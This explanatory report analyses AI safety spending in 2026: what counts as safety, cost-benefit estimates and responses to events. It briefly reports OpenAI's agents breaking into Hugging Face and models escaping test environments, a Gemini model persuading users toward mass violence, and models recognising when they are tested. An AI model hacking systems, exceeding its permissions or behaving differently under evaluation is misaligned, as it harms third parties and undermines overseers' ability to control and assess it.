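*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every leading company log each computing job and publish the share of its compute that goes to capability research. In the paper's example, a company cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm such a large cut, but it might not reveal much about safety research that takes only a few percent of a company's compute.

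### What counts as AI safety

Even with complete accounts, two analysts could reach very different totals because they define safety differently. Suppose a company spends $100 million on alignment research, $200 million on content filters, $300 million on cybersecurity and $400 million on making its products reliable. An analyst who counts only alignment research would report $100 million in safety spending, while one who also counts the other three, which all arguably qualify, would report $1 billion.

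| Activity | Reason to count it | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | They can stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen | Many of them only block offensive or embarrassing answers |
| Cybersecurity | A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model | A company would protect its trade secrets anyway |
| Reliability | People can control a system more easily if it does what they ask | Customers already pay for it, and it mostly prevents small errors |
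| Political campaigning | A law can make every developer take a precaution | It prevents harm only if the law passes and works |

Monitoring is also hard to classify as safety spending, because the same work could catch an agent trying to escape human control or one about to delete a customer's files by mistake. In August 2026, IT之家 reports, automated systems at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of them. Other systems review what agents have already done, flag about 100,000 conversations a week, and send roughly the 50 most serious to human reviewers.

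Gan points out that legitimate safety work may also make a model more capable. A method that gets a model to follow complicated instructions, for example, makes it both easier to control and more useful to customers. Accountants could record the cost as safety research, capability research or some of each, and a company that wanted to look careful would have a reason to call it safety.

A company's motive does not matter when estimating how much an additional dollar of safety spending would achieve. If the company buys cybersecurity to protect its profits and this also lowers the chance of a catastrophe, less risk remains for further spending to reduce. An analyst making this estimate should therefore count everything that reduces the risk, although it would be hard to separate the part of a cybersecurity budget that does so from the rest.

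Philanthropic totals also include some work meant to influence politics. Of the $1.16 million that Founders Pledge gave in the first half of 2026, about a third went to communications and to coordination among policy groups. One of these grants paid for opinion polls and press work to defend Britain's AI Security Institute, whose political support had weakened. A count of research spending alone would exclude that grant, though saving the institute could matter more than another research project.

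Campaign money is further from the usual meaning of safety spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American committee that can raise unlimited sums for political campaigns), began with more than $100 million from opponents of AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had stopped attracting donations by October 2026, and that committees favouring safety rules had become a major source of money. An analyst who counts the safety committees' money as spending on prevention should arguably subtract their opponents' money. Subtracting $100 million would reduce the 2025 philanthropic total by almost a fifth.

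### Safety spending and AI investment

Advocates of more safety spending often compare it with investment in AI. US private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 500 times what the philanthropists in the table gave to AI safety that year.

The ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out safety work inside AI companies, some of which the same investors paid for. Investment also pays for vast numbers of chips and the data centres to house them, and safety research needs fewer of these.

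Even a fairer ratio would not show that AI safety is underfunded. If AI investment fell by half, the same safety spending would be twice as large a share of investment, though no one would be doing more to prevent a catastrophe. The danger might also fall, because companies would develop AI more slowly, but the ratio would not measure that reduction.

The comparison is better evidence that more money is available. A 1 percent charge on US private investment in AI would have raised almost $2.9 billion in 2025, five times what the philanthropists gave.

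### The probability that current spending implies

To apply Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis to AI, take a budget of $2 billion a year. This would cover the philanthropy expected in 2026 and about $200 million from governments, but nothing from companies. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and each life were worth $2 million, the value Posner used for asteroids, the loss would be $16 quadrillion:

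$2 billion / (8 billion × $2 million) = 1 in 8 million

Society is therefore spending as though the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 in 8 million a year. This result depends on the budget and the value assigned to a life, so the table uses several budgets and adds two American values of a life, the $10 million common in the literature and the $14.2 million the Department of Transportation uses for 2025.

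| Yearly spending | $2 million per life | $10 million per life | $14.2 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.55 billion (philanthropists in 2025) | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 145 million | 1 in 207 million |
| $1.8 billion (philanthropists in 2026, expected) | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 44 million | 1 in 63 million |
| $2 billion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 57 million |
| $10 billion (if companies spend about $8 billion) | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 11 million |

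All of these odds are far below most published estimates of the danger. Ord's figure of 10 percent over a century is about 1 in 950 a year, more than 8,000 times the 1 in 8 million that a $2 billion budget implies. Even a risk of only 0.1 percent a century, or 1 in 100,000 a year, would be 80 times the implied odds. By Posner's reasoning, either estimate would justify spending more.

American estimates of the value of a life are probably too high for the whole world. At $10 million per life, a person facing Ord's odds would pay about $10,500 a year to remove the risk, which is most of the average person's income worldwide. At $2 million, they would pay about $2,100. The higher estimates make more sense if the calculation covers only Americans. For 330 million Americans at $10 million each, a budget of $2 billion implies odds of about 1 in 1.7 million.

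Posner's reduced value of $50,000 per life applies only to risks below one in a million. At that value, spending $2 billion a year implies a risk of 1 in 200,000, which is above that limit, so the reduced value doesn't apply.

### The result after Parson's correction

Under Parson's formula, the best budget is *a* times the remaining expected loss, where *a* is the percentage fall in risk for each 1 percent rise in spending. With Ord's odds and a value of $2 million per life, the expected loss is about $17 trillion a year. A budget of $2 billion would be best only if *a* were about 0.00012, in which case doubling the budget would remove less than 0.01 percent of the risk.

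The next table gives the best yearly budget at $2 million per life for other combinations of the risk and *a*.

| Value of *a* | Risk of 0.1% a century | Risk of 1% a century | Risk of 10% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (doubling spending removes about 0.7% of the danger) | $1.6 billion | $16 billion | $170 billion |
| 0.001 (about 0.07%) | $160 million | $1.6 billion | $17 billion |
| 0.0001 (about 0.007%) | $16 million | $160 million | $1.7 billion |

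If the risk is 10 percent and *a* is 0.01, Jones's cautious guess, society should spend 85 times $2 billion. If the risk is 1 percent and *a* is 0.0001, $2 billion is more than ten times what it should spend. Several other combinations would make $2 billion about right.

Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate and still argues that $2 billion is enough has to believe that more safety work would achieve almost nothing. Some people believe this because they think nobody knows how to control a much more capable AI, or that careless developers would ignore any method researchers found. Others expect quick results from better testing. The benefit may also depend on how fast spending grows, since a sudden increase could raise salaries before it produced many more trained researchers.

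Tests of current models provide a little evidence that safety work can change how AI behaves. FAR.AI, a research group, found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. Nobody knows how much this lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and none of the totals include the cost of Google's repairs.

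Unrecorded company spending of this kind also affects the corrected calculation, because the budget in Parson's formula should include everything that lowers the risk, whoever pays for it. If companies spend $8 billion a year on such work, the true budget is $10 billion. At Ord's odds, this would be the right amount if *a* were about 0.0006, five times the value that would justify $2 billion. Doubling the budget would then require another $10 billion a year and remove about 0.04 percent of the danger.

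## How well each explanation fits AI safety spending

An explanation for low spending is more convincing if it also predicts who pays, what they buy and when. Three events in 2026 help test such predictions for AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. In November, Americans elected a new Congress.

| Explanation | Who should pay | For what | When |
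|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods and externalities | Each company for itself, and countries with the most at stake | Safety work that improves the payer's own product or protects the payer | Whenever the payer gains more than it spends |
| Unfamiliarity and scope insensitivity | Anyone who has noticed an incident | Preventing a repeat of it | After visible incidents, but not after forecasts |
| Short political horizons | Governments | Measures that voters notice | After harm, or when voters care |
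| Uninsurability | Companies, with no insurer pressing them | Losses small enough for a court or customer to charge them for | At any time, since no premium falls when a company becomes safer |

The three events came within about four months of one another, and AI became more capable over the same period, so none of these tests isolates a single cause.

### What OpenAI paid for after the break-in

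On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, more than half of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the commitment consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, along with training and technical support. The first recipients include American water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks.

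This is close to what the public-goods explanation predicts. OpenAI is giving away its own product, which probably costs it less than the stated value, and some recipients may later become paying customers. Its contribution to Britain's Alignment Project is about $7.5 million. The fit is imperfect because a utility that resists an attack also protects everyone it supplies, and OpenAI captures little of that benefit. Two sums from one company are also weak evidence, and the published figures don't show how AI companies divide their whole safety budgets between their own products and research that helps everyone.

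The programme also does little about the cause of the July incident. It helps organisations resist hackers who use AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. OpenAI responded more directly in August, when it announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

Philanthropists pay for much of the work that companies have little reason to fund. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to analyse the break-in. One of them, Redwood Research, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

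Free-riding between countries fits the figures badly. Under free-riding, the country with the most at stake should pay the most. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and has five times Britain's population, but its testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain spends roughly forty times as much per resident on its centre.

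A general shortage of public money does not explain the difference either. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the US government made this pledge in July. Even spread over ten years, the yearly amount would be fifty times the testing centre's budget.

### Before and after the July break-in

Members of Congress reacted to the break-in within weeks. By 23 July they had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Republicans also began trying to restore money and staff to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, after earlier voting to cut its funding, according to Raw Story, a partisan site relaying another outlet's report (*GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump*, 2026). In August, Representative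 Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to a pending AI bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In October, a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote to the Trump administration to ask for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

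These proposals match the incident in subject as well as timing, since they mostly concern hacking and models that escape their test environments. This is what one would expect if legislators respond to dangers they have just seen. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people, but no similar event drew attention to that risk in July.

New money is harder to find. On 8 November, the US testing centre's budget was still $10 million a year. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Four months is too soon to conclude that the break-in had no effect on public spending, because Congress usually takes most of a year to pass a budget.

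Some of the policy response also began too early for the break-in to have caused it. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the testing centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The executive order on testing advanced models for hacking ability dates from the same month. Some officials had apparently already decided to act because of AI's growing abilities.

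Philanthropists moved even earlier, with most of the increase in their funding under way before July. Coefficient's giving to all causes rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, to over $1 billion, according to Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. By May 2026, its staff expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year, as they wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

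Berger told Smith that Coefficient took up AI about ten years ago because a low probability of a very large outcome justified the attention. Coefficient was reasoning from expected loss, which most people in the surveys did not do consistently. This is good evidence, at least for these donors, against the claim that money follows only visible incidents.

### A warning without a new disaster

On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, and that calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies added to it.

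A resignation is more like a forecast than an incident, so the unfamiliarity explanation predicts a weak response. The response was strong, but the break-in two months earlier had probably made such warnings easier to believe, and an insider who gives up a job attracts more notice than an estimate in a report.

The attention produced more publicity than policy. The White House Accord at the end of September was voluntary. According to Hashim and Irwin, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report in October on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked an official to set up an incident reporting system. Such a system could help with later decisions, but neither step requires companies to change anything now.

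Charitable money also did not switch to safety within weeks. Six days after Coxon's post, the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen 2026, *Public Data for Health*). On 1 October it announced $50 million for 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation 2026, *Supporting Communities*). The foundation had presumably chosen most of these grants before September, so they are weak evidence of its later priorities.

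### Voters and campaign money

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's elections by mid-October, compared with $28.4 million by Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes AI regulation. The safety side's higher spending doesn't fit the usual account of politics, in which a small industry with a lot to lose outspends a public in which each person has only a little to gain.

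However, the donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, so they were not typical members of the public. On the industry side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, partly because his own staff revolted.

Several donors told Curi that they feared industry money would silence candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, decided to give after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when the crypto industry strongly influenced candidates' positions. A political threat seems to have mattered more to donors like him than the break-in or any forecast of disaster.

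Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety on 19 November. Its founders cited the July break-in and polls in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43 percent trusted neither party to manage it.

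This fits the prediction that politicians act when voters care. Leading the Future had also adapted by then, spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the kill-switch bill and now co-chairs the caucus. But a caucus has no budget for safety research, and the change of party control had many causes besides AI, so the new Congress's funding decisions will be a better test of the prediction.

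Short horizons cannot fully explain the American budget, because British politicians also face elections and their government gives its testing institute eight times as much. The Trump administration's general opposition to regulating AI is a more obvious reason for the difference.

### Premiums and share prices

The uninsurability explanation predicts that AI companies will not get lower premiums for being safer. The evidence is consistent with this, since insurers offer little cover for AI catastrophes and many are excluding AI from ordinary policies. But this is a weak test because the prediction almost repeats the explanation. A stronger test would be whether companies that had to buy catastrophe cover spent more on safety than similar companies that did not have to.

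Share prices could also give AI companies some reason to spend on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when news of their agents' break-ins spread. Investors who expect lawsuits will pay less for shares in a careless company, so the planned sale gave OpenAI a reason to announce its cyberdefence programme, apart from any concern about the incident. But investors count only the losses that shareholders would bear, which would be a small part of the total in the worst catastrophes.

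### Disagreement, doubt and the youth of the field

Spending may be low because people disagree about the danger. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts responded to Coxon's resignation by arguing for tighter oversight instead of panic. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed.

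Disagreement about the danger explains donors' behaviour well, since those who take it most seriously give the most. Competition better explains why companies whose leaders call the danger serious still put most of their research compute into stronger models.

Doubt about whether safety work succeeds could justify a small research budget, but it is a poor reason for a small testing budget, because someone unsure whether a danger is real or a safeguard works has a reason to pay to find out. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models now often recognise when they are being tested. A sceptic might therefore expect little from testing, but the difficulty is also a reason to pay for better tests.

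The field is also young. Philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, according to the best guess in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The $1.8 billion expected for 2026 alone is more than a third of that sum. If the field's youth is the main reason spending has been low, budgets should keep growing even in years without incidents, as they did in 2025.

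### What grantmakers say limits them

Grantmakers mostly attribute the underfunding to a shortage of grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. If they direct $1 billion this year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Hazell had just left Coefficient, where he regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. He thought the field was far from being limited mainly by money or ideas.

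*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient extended a job application deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied. It adds that people able to found new organisations are also scarce.

Favaloro, who made technical grants at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, had earlier given more weight to a lack of good projects. He agreed that staff shortages had held back the organization's funding, but when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

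These grantmakers know the field well, but most were also trying to recruit. Hazell's post encourages readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours recommends the career. Favaloro's remark is more persuasive because it doesn't support the case for hiring.

AI safety has many aspiring researchers, so a lack of them is not the main problem. Experienced people who can supervise others or judge proposals are probably much harder to find. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It began with five fellows and a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. It reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work in AI safety and security.

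When grantmakers are scarce, another $100 million for ordinary grants might go unspent this year, while $1 million to hire and train grantmakers could be very valuable. The shortage may itself result from past underfunding, since few people train for jobs that do not exist. This explanation applies mainly to philanthropy, though Berger says that government institutes have also struggled to keep their staff. It does not explain the American testing centre's small budget, which the government chose.

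### Donors enriched by AI

If Anthropic's safety research uses about $1.2 billion of computing power a year, which is a rough guess, then Anthropic and philanthropists together would spend roughly $3 billion a year on AI safety. About half of that would come from Anthropic's computing power and the OpenAI Foundation's expected grants. The standard theory does not predict that people who profit from a dangerous technology will give large sums to make it safer.

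Most of the philanthropic money expected from AI fortunes has yet to arrive. Coefficient's main donors made their fortune from Facebook, though Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that other donors supplied more than $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025.

Self-interest cannot explain donations to AI safety, because a single grant probably reduces the donor's own risk of death by too little to be worth the money. The donors must care about other people's losses, a motive that the simplest models of free-riding leave out. Some donors may have joined AI companies because they were already worried about AI.

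Their other gifts also suggest that they give more for ethical reasons than to protect the industry's reputation. A campaign against factory farming that sought donations from AI workers raised $2.3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Berger argues that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong moral case but lack both paying customers and the support of most voters. On this view, free-riding and short horizons create the funding gap, and donors with unusual values fill part of it.

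### The projection of $40 billion a year

Berger told Smith in September that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes from AI safety to global health. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that if OpenAI and Anthropic both went public, this would create about $370 billion in charitable assets, of which donors would spend 10 percent a year.

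In July, Berger discussed the number with the political theorist Rob Reich at an event that became *What should we do about all this AI money?* in Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient helps fund. Berger called 10 percent plausible but stressed that the total depends on the value of two volatile companies. Reich replied that the rich have usually given away only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. He worried that AI workers would leave their money in donor-advised funds, accounts that provide an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger answered that such funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich accepted that average but said it hides donors who leave their money untouched.

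80,000 Hours expects that AI safety could receive about $5 billion a year, an eighth of the $40 billion, if Ransohoff is right. The table applies that share to $400 billion in assets, the round figure Berger used in July.

| Share of assets given each year | All causes | AI safety | AI safety if the assets lose half their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ransohoff's assumption) | $40 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
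| 5% (the usual minimum for private foundations) | $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 1.5% (Reich's upper figure) | $6 billion | $750 million | $375 million |

The amount in the bottom row would add less than half of what philanthropists already expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Reich also thought the projection might be too low, because donors who believe AI will soon end scarcity have little reason to save their money for later causes. But if $5 billion a year did arrive and the number of grantmakers stayed the same, each would have to give out $83 million to $167 million annually.

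### Independence and a fall in the market

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies being examined. A group that investigates Anthropic might be funded by people who own Anthropic shares, and a damaging report could make those people poorer. Berger rejects the suggestion that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation" and says it has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan's concern is about incentives, and it applies even if no donor has interfered.

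Public money can compromise independence too. The White House recently asked officials at the American testing centre to report to it informally, according to ABC News, and critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Reich objects to private money because large donors use their wealth to influence public life and voters cannot remove them.

A fall in AI companies' share prices would cut donations to safety work, but how much this mattered would depend on the cause. If prices fell because AI stopped improving, the danger would probably shrink too, so less safety work would be needed. If they fell because of a serious accident or a price war, the donations could disappear while the danger stayed the same or grew.

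Effective altruism, the movement that supplies many of these donors, tries to do the most good per dollar. It has already lost one major donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange failed in 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that the movement is still dealing with his collapse. Donors can reduce the risk by selling AI shares early and holding other assets. Berger advises people who already have cash to give it away faster, partly to build organisations that can use the later money well.
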